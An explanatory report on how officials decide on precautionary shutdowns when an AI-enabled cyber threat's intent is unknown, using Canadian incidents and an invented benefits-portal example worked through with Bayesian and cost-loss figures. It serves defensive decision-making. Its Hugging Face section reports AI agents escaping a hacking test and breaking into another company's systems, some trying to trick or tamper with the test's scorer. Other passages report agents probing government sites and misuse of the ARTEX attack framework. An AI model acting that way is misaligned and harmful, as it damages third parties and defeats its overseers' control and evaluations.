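# Precautionary restrictions against uncertain AI threats when the adversary's intent is unknown

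## What has to be decided, and what is known at the time

A precautionary restriction is a limit on a system's use that someone imposes before confirming the threat it guards against. Governments and security teams impose them on computer systems when waiting for proof might do more harm than acting without it. They may close a website, switch off part of a service, block an AI model or bar its supplier.

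Canada gave public notice of such a measure on 30 November 2026. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026), officials said that over several weeks they had detected unauthorised activity in government networks, apparently by malicious actors "using AI-enabled tools". They did not name an attacker, but warned that the government might take some public web pages and services offline as a precaution while it patched security flaws in its software.

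Global Affairs Canada had already dealt with a breach of New Export Controls Online (NEXCOL), which handles permits for trade in controlled goods such as firearms. The department learned of the breach on 25 November, according to its *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026). It took NEXCOL offline, tested it and restored it on 28 November, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Canada Says Export Permit Breach Affected 125,000 Documents* reports that the minister, Anita Anand, did not give the figures until 1 December, when she said the breach affected about 4,600 people and organisations and 125,000 documents. The European Commission and Britain's benefits department also had services offline that autumn after AI-assisted attacks, though Canada did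 not link those cases to its own, as WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* noted.

Canadian officials closed services that season for several reasons. Global Affairs closed NEXCOL after finding a breach, and the Defence Department closed a military recruitment portal because of suspicious activity. The technology news outlet BetaKit reported that in October the government shut some websites after the discovery of two vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used on websites around the world. There was no reported sign of an intruder on those sites.

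The Government of Canada's Cyber Security Event Management Plan, which guides federal departments, distinguishes incidents from events. An incident has resulted in a compromise, such as a data breach. Events also include newly disclosed vulnerabilities, intelligence that someone may be planning an attack, and unusual network activity. A precautionary restriction is a response to an event that nobody has yet shown to be an incident. The recruitment portal and the October websites are clear cases, while the closure of NEXCOL mostly contained damage already under way.

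### Closing a service, or limiting a model

In all of those cases, the government closed its own systems. Closing an exposed system removes a target, whoever the attacker is and whatever tools they use, but it protects only that system, and ordinary users lose access while it is closed. Prime Minister Mark Carney defended the practice on 1 December, telling reporters that patching often means suspending a service and that officials now have much less time to act than they once did (The Canadian Press, *Carney says threat of AI-powered cyberattacks will only increase*, 2026).

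The other kind of restriction applies to the tool. A developer can suspend an AI model or cut off some of its uses, and a government can bar a supplier from its contracts. Such a restriction may protect every target the model could have helped someone attack. But it doesn't stop an attacker who uses a different tool, and it affects all the model's legitimate users, including defenders. *Frontier artificial intelligence*, from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, describes the most capable models as something organisations can see as both a risk and a tool, and cites the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to find vulnerabilities without human help. A security team without access to such a model has less help finding the flaws that attackers look for.

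For a federal service in Canada, the event management plan leaves the first decision to the departmental "business owner", the official responsible for the affected system, or to that official's superiors up to the deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant. The government's chief information officer, in the Treasury Board Secretariat, can order a deputy head to act, including to disconnect a system that puts the rest of the government at risk. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives technical direction and advice, and decides jointly with the chief information officer's staff how serious an event is. If several institutions face severe harm, an emergency operations centre under the public safety ministry takes over coordination.

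The developer of an AI model usually has the most direct control over it, because it runs the service through which customers reach the model. If the model's files are already public, the developer lacks this control, since nobody can recall the copies. A ministry, advised by the national cyber agency, may have the power to exclude the supplier from government work. The owner of a single public service can do little more than stop using the model in that service.

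This division of labour also splits up the information needed for the decision. The service owner knows how a day offline would affect the people who depend on the service. The cyber agency knows what other departments are seeing, which may be the best clue that an odd pattern in one log is part of something larger. Neither can weigh the decision well alone, and coordination between them has been poor. The Government of Canada's *Gaps exist in the federal government's approach* (2025) describes a major attack on a federal department in which slow coordination and limited information sharing delayed the response by 7 days, which gave the attacker that much longer with access to public servants' personal information. The auditors also found that 119 of 204 federal organisations had no obligation to use the central agencies' cyber security services.

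The event management plan requires departments to send a first report within an hour of detecting an incident and a detailed one within 24 hours. It sets no deadline for deciding to shut something down, but it advises departments to document in advance who may make that decision, so that they can make it quickly. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) have similarly urged leaders everywhere to assess who is accountable and to give cyber leaders authority.

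### Three things the decision-maker does not know

The decision-maker starts with a warning, which does not establish whether the activity is real, what it can do, or what it is for. These unknowns are easy to confuse. "We don't know what we're dealing with" can refer to any of them, but each needs a different remedy.

The most basic doubt is whether the activity is real. A burst of strange requests picked up by monitoring software can come from an attacker, a badly written script or a fault in the monitoring. Defence closed its recruitment portal while this was still uncertain. On 3 December the Cyber Centre announced that further analysis had found no data breach there, according to NetNewsLedger's *Federal cyber agency says export system breach contained to one department* (2026).

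An attempted attack can also be real and achieve nothing. Transluce, a San Francisco laboratory that monitors AI activity, reported that an AI agent (an AI model that uses software tools to act over many steps, with little or no human direction at each step) had tried to break into the website of Library and Archives Canada in May and June 2026. Its report counted 899 search queries into divorce records from 1905 to 1911, according to The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026). Thirteen of them contained attack payloads, pieces of text meant to expose a weakness in the search function. The Cyber Centre saw no indication that the agent had got in, as Nichols (2026) reported in *"No indication" AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt*.

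The attackers did get into NEXCOL, but what they had been able to do there became public only gradually. On 30 November the government did not disclose whether anyone had stolen information. By the next day news reports, including Scripps News' *Canada confirms government data stolen in cyberattack* (2026), were describing a theft, but in an update that day Anand gave the number of documents without saying what they contained or whether anyone had copied them. Defence Minister David McGuinty confirmed on 2 December that the attackers had taken information from the foreign ministry, but said he did not know its nature, according to an EFE report in Gestión, *Canadá afirma haber "contenido" el ciberataque contra sus sistemas gubernamentales*. By then Global Affairs had closed the system, repaired it and reopened it. The public, at least, did not learn the reason for the closure until four days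 after it ended.

McGuinty told journalists the same day that it was "difficult to ascribe motive" and suggested that criminals, states or hackers could be behind an attack (Bronskill, 2026, *McGuinty says it's 'difficult to ascribe motive' for apparent cyberattack*). He would not speculate about Russia or China. According to EFE, he also cautioned that the authorities might be unable to identify the culprits publicly for national security reasons. The government may therefore have known more than it disclosed, and outsiders should be careful about inferring from its silence that it did not know.

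Adversary intent, meaning what the party behind an activity wants to achieve, is separate from attribution, the judgement of who is responsible. In his speech that day, McGuinty said that hostile states collect intelligence in other people's networks, establish access for later, build strategic leverage and may disrupt essential systems in a crisis. A department that knew for certain which state it was facing would still have to work out which of these was going on, and the expected harm differs greatly between them. Attribution is also uncertain. The event management plan describes it as "error prone", since many actors disguise their tracks, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) warned in June that AI lets less skilled attackers carry out more sophisticated attacks. If that is right, the quality of an attack is now weaker evidence of who carried it out.

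McGuinty's list of suspects also omits the possibility that an AI agent does harm no person wants. An out-of-scope agent does something that nobody with authority over it asked for or permitted, and the Library and Archives case may be an example. Transluce found the episode consistent with similar incidents involving agents from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, but did not "confidently attribute" it to them. The payloads entered in the search box are the same whatever the intent, but the federal plan defines a cyber threat as an activity "intended to compromise" a system's security. If the agent was only looking for old divorce records, it is hard to say whether anyone had that intent.

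Intent matters when deciding how to respond, though there is a case for setting it aside, since a patch closes a hole to everyone. The plan also leaves intent out of the factors that decide how strongly to respond, which are likelihood, the exposure of vulnerable systems, the breadth of the impact and the strength of existing controls. But likelihood depends partly on intent, because a thief who finds a way into a database will probably use it, while a researcher will probably report it. Intent also affects what else might work, since a telephone call to a developer may stop a stray agent but will not stop a criminal.

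### Probabilities and losses in plain words

A decision-maker who cannot settle these doubts can still estimate how likely each explanation is. The prior probability of an explanation is how likely it seems before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior probability is how likely it seems afterward. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence. A security team that sees strange requests every week, nearly all of them harmless, starts with a low prior for a serious attack. If the latest requests turn out to target a flaw that became public yesterday, the posterior should be higher.

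It is easy to base a prior about an attacker on the wrong evidence. NDTV Profit's *Canada Detects AI-Assisted Cyberattack, May Shut Down Public-Facing Websites Temporarily* reported that Canadian intelligence had earlier judged Russia and China very likely to remain responsible for most attributable state-linked activity of this sort, and rightly added that the assessment did not tie either country to the current incident. The assessment is also a poor prior because it covers only activity that is state-linked and that analysts can attribute. A service owner would first need to know how often an intrusion is the work of a state rather than a criminal gang or a stray agent, and the assessment gives no estimate of that.

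The possible losses differ greatly in size, so the decision depends on their size as well as their probability. The expected loss of a response is the sum of the losses it might lead to, each multiplied by its probability. Leaving a service open risks losses from an attack, while closing it almost certainly harms people who cannot use it. Closing the service can therefore be justified even when an attack is unlikely, if the damage would be large enough, and may not be justified when an attack is likely but the attacker could do little.

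Warnings can fail in two ways. A false alarm is a warning without a real threat, and a restriction based on one burdens users without protecting them. A missed attack is one that came without warning or whose warning nobody acted on in time. For a given quality of evidence, an official who closes services on weaker signs will miss fewer attacks but act on more false alarms.

It can be hard to tell afterwards which of these has happened. The analysts found no breach of the recruitment portal, which makes the closure look like a false alarm, but they would also have found none if the closure had stopped someone who was trying to get in. The public record does not show whether anyone was trying.

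### An invented case: the benefits portal

Real cases have gaps of this kind, so an invented case is useful for working through the decision. Suppose a government runs an online portal where people apply for benefits, check their claims and change the bank account that receives the money. One morning the monitoring software raises an alert for automated probing, a stream of requests that try unusual inputs in the portal's forms faster than a person could type. There is no sign yet that anything has got through. The service owner, who is on the phone with the national cyber agency, has to decide what to do.

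She has three explanations to consider. A hostile operator, whether a criminal group, a state or a lone hacker, may be looking for a way in. An out-of-scope agent may have strayed into the portal while doing another task. Or the cause may be harmless: an authorised security test that nobody told her about, researchers scanning the internet for weak sites, or an error in the detector. The first two differ in whether anyone wanted the probing, so a criminal who sends an AI agent to do it is still a hostile operator.

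She can do nothing, take the portal offline for a day, or switch it to read-only mode, in which people can see their claims but cannot submit or change anything. The result of each depends on which explanation is true.

| Response | Hostile operator | Out-of-scope agent | Harmless cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The operator keeps looking and may steal records or redirect payments | The agent may give up, or may find a flaw and use it | Nobody loses anything |
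| Read-only mode | Payments are safer, but records remain open to theft | The agent can alter less, but may still reach private data | People cannot apply or report changes |
| Offline for a day | The public way in is shut, though not to someone already inside the network | The agent is shut out, and there is time to trace its developer | People lose the whole service for a day |

How well read-only mode, the middle option, works depends on the adversary's purpose, which is what she knows least about. It may be close to the best she can do if the adversary wants to redirect payments. It achieves much less against someone who wants the records, because it still allows reading.

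Some of the harmless explanations are easy to check. She can ask the security staff whether they are running a test, and an engineer can compare the alert with the raw logs to see whether the requests exist. Neither check requires guessing anyone's motives. If no test is running and the requests are real, the remaining explanations are research scanning, a stray agent and a hostile operator, which can look much the same from inside the portal.

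## Estimating the threat when intent is unknown

The alert at the benefits portal does not show anyone's intent, but it fits some explanations better than others. The service owner can therefore use it to assign probabilities to her three: a hostile operator, an out-of-scope agent and a harmless cause.

If the explanations on her list overlap, she will count some possibilities twice. Leaving one out in effect gives it a probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise. By late 2026 there were too many known cases of AI agents acting on their own to leave that explanation out, though a list of attackers and harmless causes might have been enough a few years earlier. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, noted that one of Meta's models had, by the company's own account, connected to the internet and compromised another organisation's systems. It also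 noted 19 instances in which two other models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, took unauthorised actions on the live internet. These cases don't show how often agents act on their own, since nobody knows how many went unnoticed, but they rule out a prior of zero.

### From an alert to probabilities

Suppose the owner assigns a prior probability of 0.02 to a hostile operator probing the portal on a given morning and 0.03 to an out-of-scope agent. The remaining 0.95 covers harmless causes, which at this stage include mornings when nothing unusual happens. In a real case, she would start from the portal's history and adjust for what the cyber agency was seeing elsewhere.

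She also has to judge how probable this alert would be under each explanation. She thinks a hostile operator would trigger it only 80 per cent of the time, because some work slowly enough to escape the detector. She estimates 60 per cent for a stray agent and 5 per cent for a harmless morning. To apply Bayes' rule, she multiplies each prior by the probability of the alert under that explanation, then divides each product by the sum of all three.

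| Explanation | Prior | Probability of this alert | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile operator | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.0160 | 0.20 |
| Out-of-scope agent | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.0180 | 0.22 |
| Harmless cause | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.58 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0815 | 1.00 |

Out of 10,000 mornings, a hostile operator is at work on 200 and sets off the alert on 160 of them. A stray agent is present on 300 and sets it off on 180. The other 9,500 mornings are harmless, but 5 per cent of them, or 475, still produce an alert. In total, there are 815 mornings with an alert, and a hostile operator is the cause on 160 of them, or about a fifth.

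The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable that evidence is under one explanation than under another. The alert is 16 times as probable with a hostile operator as with a harmless cause, and 12 times as probable with a stray agent as with a harmless cause. It is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, and raises her estimate of that from 5 per cent to 42 per cent. But it is only 1.33 times as probable with a hostile operator as with a stray agent, which makes it very poor evidence of intent.

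A second alert may add less information than the first. If she applied the same three probabilities again, her estimate for a harmless cause would fall from 58 per cent to 9 per cent, but that calculation is right only if the two alerts are independent, given the explanation. A faulty detector that misread the traffic at nine o'clock will probably misread it again at ten, in which case the second alert adds almost no information.

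### The base-rate problem

A harmless cause is still the most likely explanation for an alert, even though the detector catches four hostile operators in five. Harmless mornings are so common that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are attacks to detect. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson described this problem in 2000 in *The base-rate fallacy and the difficulty of intrusion detection*. The fallacy is judging an alert by how well the detector recognises attacks while ignoring how rare attacks are.

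Axelsson argued that a useful detector needs a very low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate, and the portal's figures support this. If a better detector caught every hostile operator and every stray agent but still gave a false alarm on 5 per cent of harmless mornings, the posterior probability of a harmless cause would fall only from 58 to 49 per cent. If the detector instead caught no more than before but gave a tenth as many false alarms, that probability would fall to 12 per cent.

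Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, calculated how many analysts an organisation would need to handle false alarms. If its network received 2.5 terabytes a day and its detector wrongly flagged 0.37 per cent of packets (the small units in which data travels), the detector would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alerts per analyst per hour, the organisation would need about 37,000 analysts on each shift.

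No security team works that way, and the figure depends heavily on counting individual packets. Erbacher grants that counting whole sessions reduces the problem. He also cites a survey of large companies in which 37 per cent of the security executives reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour. A team can manage that many, but 52 per cent of the alerts were false positives, which is close to the portal's 58 per cent.

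An official who has learned that most alerts are false may make the opposite mistake and dismiss this one, although a 42 per cent chance of trouble is not small. Priors also go out of date. If the cyber agency reported a wave of attacks on government sites, the owner might raise her prior for a hostile operator from 0.02 to 0.10 and lower her prior for a harmless cause to 0.87. The same alert would then imply a 57 per cent chance of a hostile operator.

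### A tool with many kinds of user

Suppose an engineer studies the requests and recognises ARTEX, a framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it in July 2026. The operator chooses a target and a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, the developer meant it for security teams testing systems they owned or had permission to assess.

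Others soon began using ARTEX. By November, Microsoft had observed both state-sponsored and financially motivated groups using it, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). These included two North Korean groups and Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group known for spying on telephone companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reported that, according to the FBI, various malicious actors had run ARTEX campaigns since at least August, in sectors from banking to health care.

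Finding ARTEX therefore does little to show whether an operator is a criminal or works for a state. Suppose the owner thinks a hostile operator at her portal is 70 per cent likely to be a criminal and 30 per cent likely to work for a state. If 25 per cent of such criminals and 30 per cent of such state groups use ARTEX, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and finding it raises the probability of a state operator from 30 to 34 per cent. These usage rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones, but because so many criminals and state groups use ARTEX, the true ratio seems unlikely to be large.

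The discovery helps more with her other explanations. It makes a detector fault much less likely, and also an agent that strayed from an ordinary office task, since such an agent would have little reason to run a hacking framework. But a tester may have entered the wrong address, or ARTEX's agents may have gone beyond the systems their operator was allowed to test, which would make them out-of-scope agents.

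Microsoft said that technical details such as the source address are also poor clues, because ARTEX's users can and do change them. Behaviour is harder to disguise. ARTEX sends bursts of varied requests and moves between stages of an attack faster than a person could, which makes it easier to detect. But this pattern only identifies the software, which anyone may be running.

A victim could learn much more from the operator's instructions but hardly ever sees them. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Check Point saw some after finding ten badly configured ARTEX installations that exposed their full databases. In one campaign, the operator wanted cryptocurrency. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages over 292 objectives with no further prompting, and the operator earned nothing. A target might have taken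 that much activity for the work of a large and capable organisation.

The European Commission detected an intrusion on 22 October, confirmed it four days later and took several applications offline as a precaution. By 19 November it had said that the attackers misused a publicly available AI tool, which it did not name. When asked what the attackers wanted, a spokesperson replied that this was "more a question for the threat actor", according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems*. TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools* reported that nobody had claimed responsibility or demanded money, and that no stolen data had appeared for sale. That counts a little against extortion. One would expect it from a spy, but also from a thief who found nothing worth selling or had not yet tried to sell the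 data.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

Evidence about intent is useful when it would be common under one explanation and rare under the others. The choice of target is often the first such evidence available. Suppose most of the logged requests went to the form where claimants change their bank accounts. If the owner would expect that from half of hostile operators but only a tenth of stray agents and a tenth of harmless causes, her estimates become 55 per cent for a hostile operator, 12 per cent for a stray agent and 33 per cent for a harmless cause. In the Library and Archives Canada case, the target made a hostile operator less likely, because few criminals have any use for divorce records from 1905 to 1911.

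Knowing what kind of organisation attackers usually target can help in the same way, if the figures come from similar organisations. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* attributed 38 per cent of the activity CERT-EU recorded that year to espionage or to gaining access for later use, and 30 per cent to cybercrime. But the report covers EU institutions and the organisations around them, and a portal that pays out money probably attracts a larger share of thieves.

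A broken script tends to repeat the same request, while an attacker who fails in one place tries another. Requests that keep changing in response to the portal's defences are therefore less likely to have a harmless cause. They do little to show whether a person or an AI agent is sending them, because an agent can be at least as persistent.

How attackers use stolen data is even better evidence of their motive. A ransom demand or a redirected payment leaves little doubt. This evidence comes only after the loss, so it can guide the response to a breach but not precautions against one.

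The quickest way to settle the matter is for an AI developer to call the portal's owner, say that the agent is its own, and prove it by stopping the requests. She would then hardly need the other evidence. The proof matters because an attacker could make the same call. The absence of a call is much weaker evidence. If only one developer in ten would notice a stray agent and call within a few hours, a morning without a call multiplies the odds of a stray agent, against either of the other explanations, by just 0.9.

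The owner of the portal has none of this evidence yet. She has one alert, and her estimates remain 0.20, 0.22 and 0.58.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had good reason to suspect a criminal or a state, because the activity was skilled and lasted for days, and no one had announced a test.

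The following week OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible for the break-in. They had been taking ExploitGym, an internal test of hacking ability, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI's security team had noticed unusual activity but had not connected it with the break-in. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

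OpenAI came forward as the owner only after the victim had detected the intrusion, stopped it and told the public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Early silence is weak evidence mainly because a developer can't claim an agent if it doesn't know the agent has escaped.

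OpenAI's first account of what the agents wanted was also incomplete. In July it said that they were fixed on finding solutions to the test. A fuller answer came in August from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to a summary by one of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), the agents most often said they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Some were looking for solutions to particular tasks, and others for credentials or shared infrastructure.

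This happened because the agents had wrongly concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would fail them if they had obviously cheated. An analyst with only Hugging Face's logs could hardly have guessed this motive.

The investigators could do better because they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. Such reasoning is unusually direct evidence of intent, though it may not fully explain what drives a model. Nearly all of the data came from 7 to 13 July, and the agreement with OpenAI did not cover some questions, such as how far the security breach extended. METR took no payment for the work.

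Hundreds of agents took part in breaking into another company's systems. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own review told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which may be true. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. By the definition used here, they were out-of-scope agents.

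Before July 2026, the portal's owner might have taken several days of determined, coordinated probing as a strong sign of a hostile operator. She now knows from this case that stray agents can behave the same way, so she should treat such probing as weaker evidence of a hostile operator.

### Putting doubt into words

The owner will have to explain her estimate to people who want a one-sentence answer. "Likely" and "possible" mean different things to different readers. The US intelligence agencies' standard for such words, Intelligence Community Directive 203, gives each term a range of probabilities. The Director of National Intelligence issued the current version in 2015.

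| Terms in Directive 203 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, a harmless cause at the portal is "likely", at 58 per cent, and a hostile operator is "very unlikely", at just under 20 per cent before rounding. Both terms are correct, but a minister who heard them would probably leave the portal open and think no more about it, even though a one-in-five chance is enough to justify a precaution against many harms. The terms convey only probability, so the owner would do better to give the number and say what is at stake.

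The directive distinguishes probability, which is how likely something is, from confidence (high, moderate or low), which is how good the basis for that judgement is. Analysts may not put the two in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse them. For example, one can be highly confident that a tossed coin has an even chance of landing heads. The owner's 20 per cent deserves low confidence because it rests on priors that she partly guessed. Where people cannot agree on a prior at all, she may have to work with a range.

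Judgements about ARTEX show both kinds of statement in use. CERT-EU gave a probability when it said that attacks on EU bodies "highly likely" involved the tool. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that the security company CrowdStrike assessed with moderate confidence that the attacker behind a campaign against South Korean financial institutions was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. "Moderate confidence" is a comment on the evidence, and a reader who takes it to mean about 60 per cent is adding a number that CrowdStrike didn't give. Neither organisation is bound by the American directive, so its table shouldn't be used to interpret their words.

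### Models of AI-enabled cyber risk

An owner whose priors are partly guesses might get better ones from experts. Researchers have been trying to quantify the cyber risk that AI adds, but they have little history to work from. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, an early paper in this effort from March 2025, argued that the first risk models would have to rely heavily on expert judgement, as nuclear power regulators sometimes do.

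That December, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed attempt in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they multiplied estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. If 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5 per cent succeed and each success costs 200,000 dollars, the expected loss is 20 million dollars a year.

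Murray and colleagues first estimated these quantities assuming that AI gives attackers no real help, then estimated how they would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. The benchmarks were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. Nine cybersecurity experts gave their best guesses with upper and lower limits, discussed them, and revised them. The researchers then used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing thousands of random combinations of values from the resulting ranges, to get a spread of possible losses.

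The best AI of autumn 2025 raised the estimated loss for seven of the nine kinds of attack, and a system able to do all the benchmark tasks raised it further. For the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, the same autumn 2025 AI lowered the estimated loss, because small decreases in several factors multiplied into a large one. Murray and colleagues suspect that this decrease was partly due to a fault in the method.

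The human experts had considered only one of the nine kinds of attack, ransomware against small businesses. Each had to make 50 estimates for it, and only nine of the 43 people invited had agreed to take part. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers asked a language model to play five different experts. For ransomware, which both had estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, the increase in total risk calculated from the human estimates was in places more than ten times as large as the one calculated from the model's.

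The human experts also disagreed on how sure to be. Someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's should give a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed that rule, and the correlations ranged from 0.08, almost none, to 0.8. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The language models' bias is hard to correct for because its direction seems to depend on the model. In a later comparison, *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of simulated experts again gave probabilities close to those of human panels but differed from them on counts. This time, however, one of the models, Opus 4.1, gave higher estimates of risk than the humans, with a typical gap of 12.8 percentage points from one of the panels. Agreement with experts also does not guarantee accuracy. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*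 (2026) doubted whether the usual ways of collecting expert opinion suit such a new and technical subject, since few people know both AI and the field at risk.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply much the same quantities to set common limits for AI developers. Their baseline is an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about 500 billion dollars a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 billion to 1 trillion. They treat the 16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. Their figures for what AI adds are their own illustrative assumptions.

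These ranges are wide because errors in the factors multiply. If each of four factors is 50 per cent too high, their product is about five times too high. The models are still useful for finding which factor people disagree about and for comparing one kind of attack with another.

These models are less help to someone responding to an alert. Turning an annual figure for the whole world into a prior for one website on one morning would take many further assumptions. The models also take intent as given. Murray and colleagues derive it from the type of attacker and the method of attack, so an attacker classed as a thief is assumed from the start to intend theft. Both papers' cyber estimates cover only misuse, in which a human wants the harm, so they exclude incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

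### When intent changes the response

The intent matters to the owner's decision only when the best response to one explanation would be a poor response to another. Taking the portal offline shuts out a hostile operator and a stray agent equally well, so when she judges whether the measure would work, she can add the two posteriors to get 42 per cent. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its systems before OpenAI had identified the source. The Commission took applications offline without saying who the attackers were or what they wanted.

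Adding the posteriors is a mistake, though, when she estimates how much damage the measure would prevent. A criminal who finds a flaw in the bank account form will try to redirect as many payments as possible. A stray agent might do the same damage by accident, but it might also give up, or take one record and leave. If the expected damage differs that much, she has to multiply each posterior, 0.20 and 0.22, by its own expected loss.

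What she should do besides closing the portal also depends on the intent. If she suspects a stray agent, she should call AI developers. If a thief has the records, the claimants need to watch their bank accounts, but a copy in a developer's test logs mainly needs to be deleted. A government that hopes to deter a state needs to know which state it is, with more certainty than a service owner needs to switch off a website.

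The owner's hardest choice is between a full closure and read-only mode, which protects payments but not records. An alert for automated probing is about equally likely whether a hostile operator wants money or data, so she cannot choose based on the alert. She would learn more from which pages the requests targeted.

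## Weighing the cost of a restriction against the loss it would prevent

The portal's owner has her probabilities, but to decide, she must also compare the damage a closure would prevent with the harm it would do. People who depend on the weather face a similar choice when they hear a forecast, and meteorologists have a simple rule for it called the cost-loss rule.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a fruit grower hears that there may be a frost. Heating the orchard overnight costs her C, whether or not the frost comes. If she leaves the heaters off and the frost comes, she loses L.

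| | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Heat the orchard | C | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

If the probability of frost is p, doing nothing has an expected loss of pL, while heating costs C. Heating is better when pL is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/L. This ratio is her action threshold, the probability above which the precaution is worth its cost. If heating costs 2,000 euros and the crop is worth 40,000, she should light the heaters whenever the chance of frost is above 5 per cent. If heating cost more than the crop was worth, the threshold would be above 100 per cent and no forecast could justify lighting the heaters.

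Meteorologists studied the rule to find out what a forecast is worth to its user. In 1977 the American meteorologist Allan Murphy used it to compare several kinds of forecast, including plain ones ("frost" or "no frost") and ones that give a probability. If the chance of frost is 10 per cent, a forecast of "no frost" does no harm to a grower who would protect the crop only at 50 per cent or more, but it misleads one who would do so at 5 per cent.

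If the heaters prevent only a fraction e of the loss, a grower who lights them pays C and still expects to lose (1 − e)pL. Lighting them is better when C + (1 − e)pL is less than pL, which simplifies to p > C/(eL). Heaters that save half the crop therefore double her threshold from 5 to 10 per cent.

Frost has no intent, but an intruder may have any of several, each with its own probability and its own loss. The rule extends easily to this case. The decision-maker multiplies each probability by its loss, adds the results, and acts if e times the sum is greater than C:

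e × (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …) > C

A harmless cause adds nothing to the sum, because its loss is zero. It still affects the decision, since the more probable it is, the less probability is left for the others.

### The portal in figures

Suppose the owner expects a loss of 5 million euros over the next day if a hostile operator is behind the probing and she does nothing. That figure covers redirected payments, repairs and the harm to people whose records are stolen. She expects a loss of 1 million euros if the cause is an out-of-scope agent, because the agent may give up or do little. Both figures are averages that account for failed attempts. She expects no loss if the cause is harmless.

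Before rounding, her posterior probabilities are 0.196 for a hostile operator and 0.221 for a stray agent. The expected loss if she does nothing is therefore 0.98 million plus 0.22 million, or 1.20 million euros.

She estimates that taking the portal offline for a day would cost 0.4 million and prevent 80 per cent of the loss. Read-only mode would cost 0.1 million and prevent 50 per cent. The net gain of each measure is the loss it prevents minus its cost.

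| Response | Cost (€ million) | Share of loss prevented | Loss prevented (€ million) | Net gain (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Read-only mode | 0.10 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Offline for a day | 0.40 | 80% | 0.96 | 0.56 |

Going offline comes out ahead, but only by 0.06 million. It prevents 0.36 million more than read-only mode and costs 0.30 million more.

The owner can also work out in advance how large the expected loss, E (in millions), must be before she changes her response. Read-only mode is better than doing nothing when 0.5E is greater than 0.1, which means E is above 0.2. Going offline is better than read-only mode when 0.8E − 0.4 is greater than 0.5E − 0.1, which means E is above 1.0. She should leave the portal alone if E is below 0.2, make it read-only if E is between 0.2 and 1.0, and take it offline if E is above 1.0.

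If she had compared taking the portal offline only with doing nothing, her switching point would have been 0.5 million, and she would have taken it offline in every case between 0.5 and 1.0 million, where read-only mode is better.

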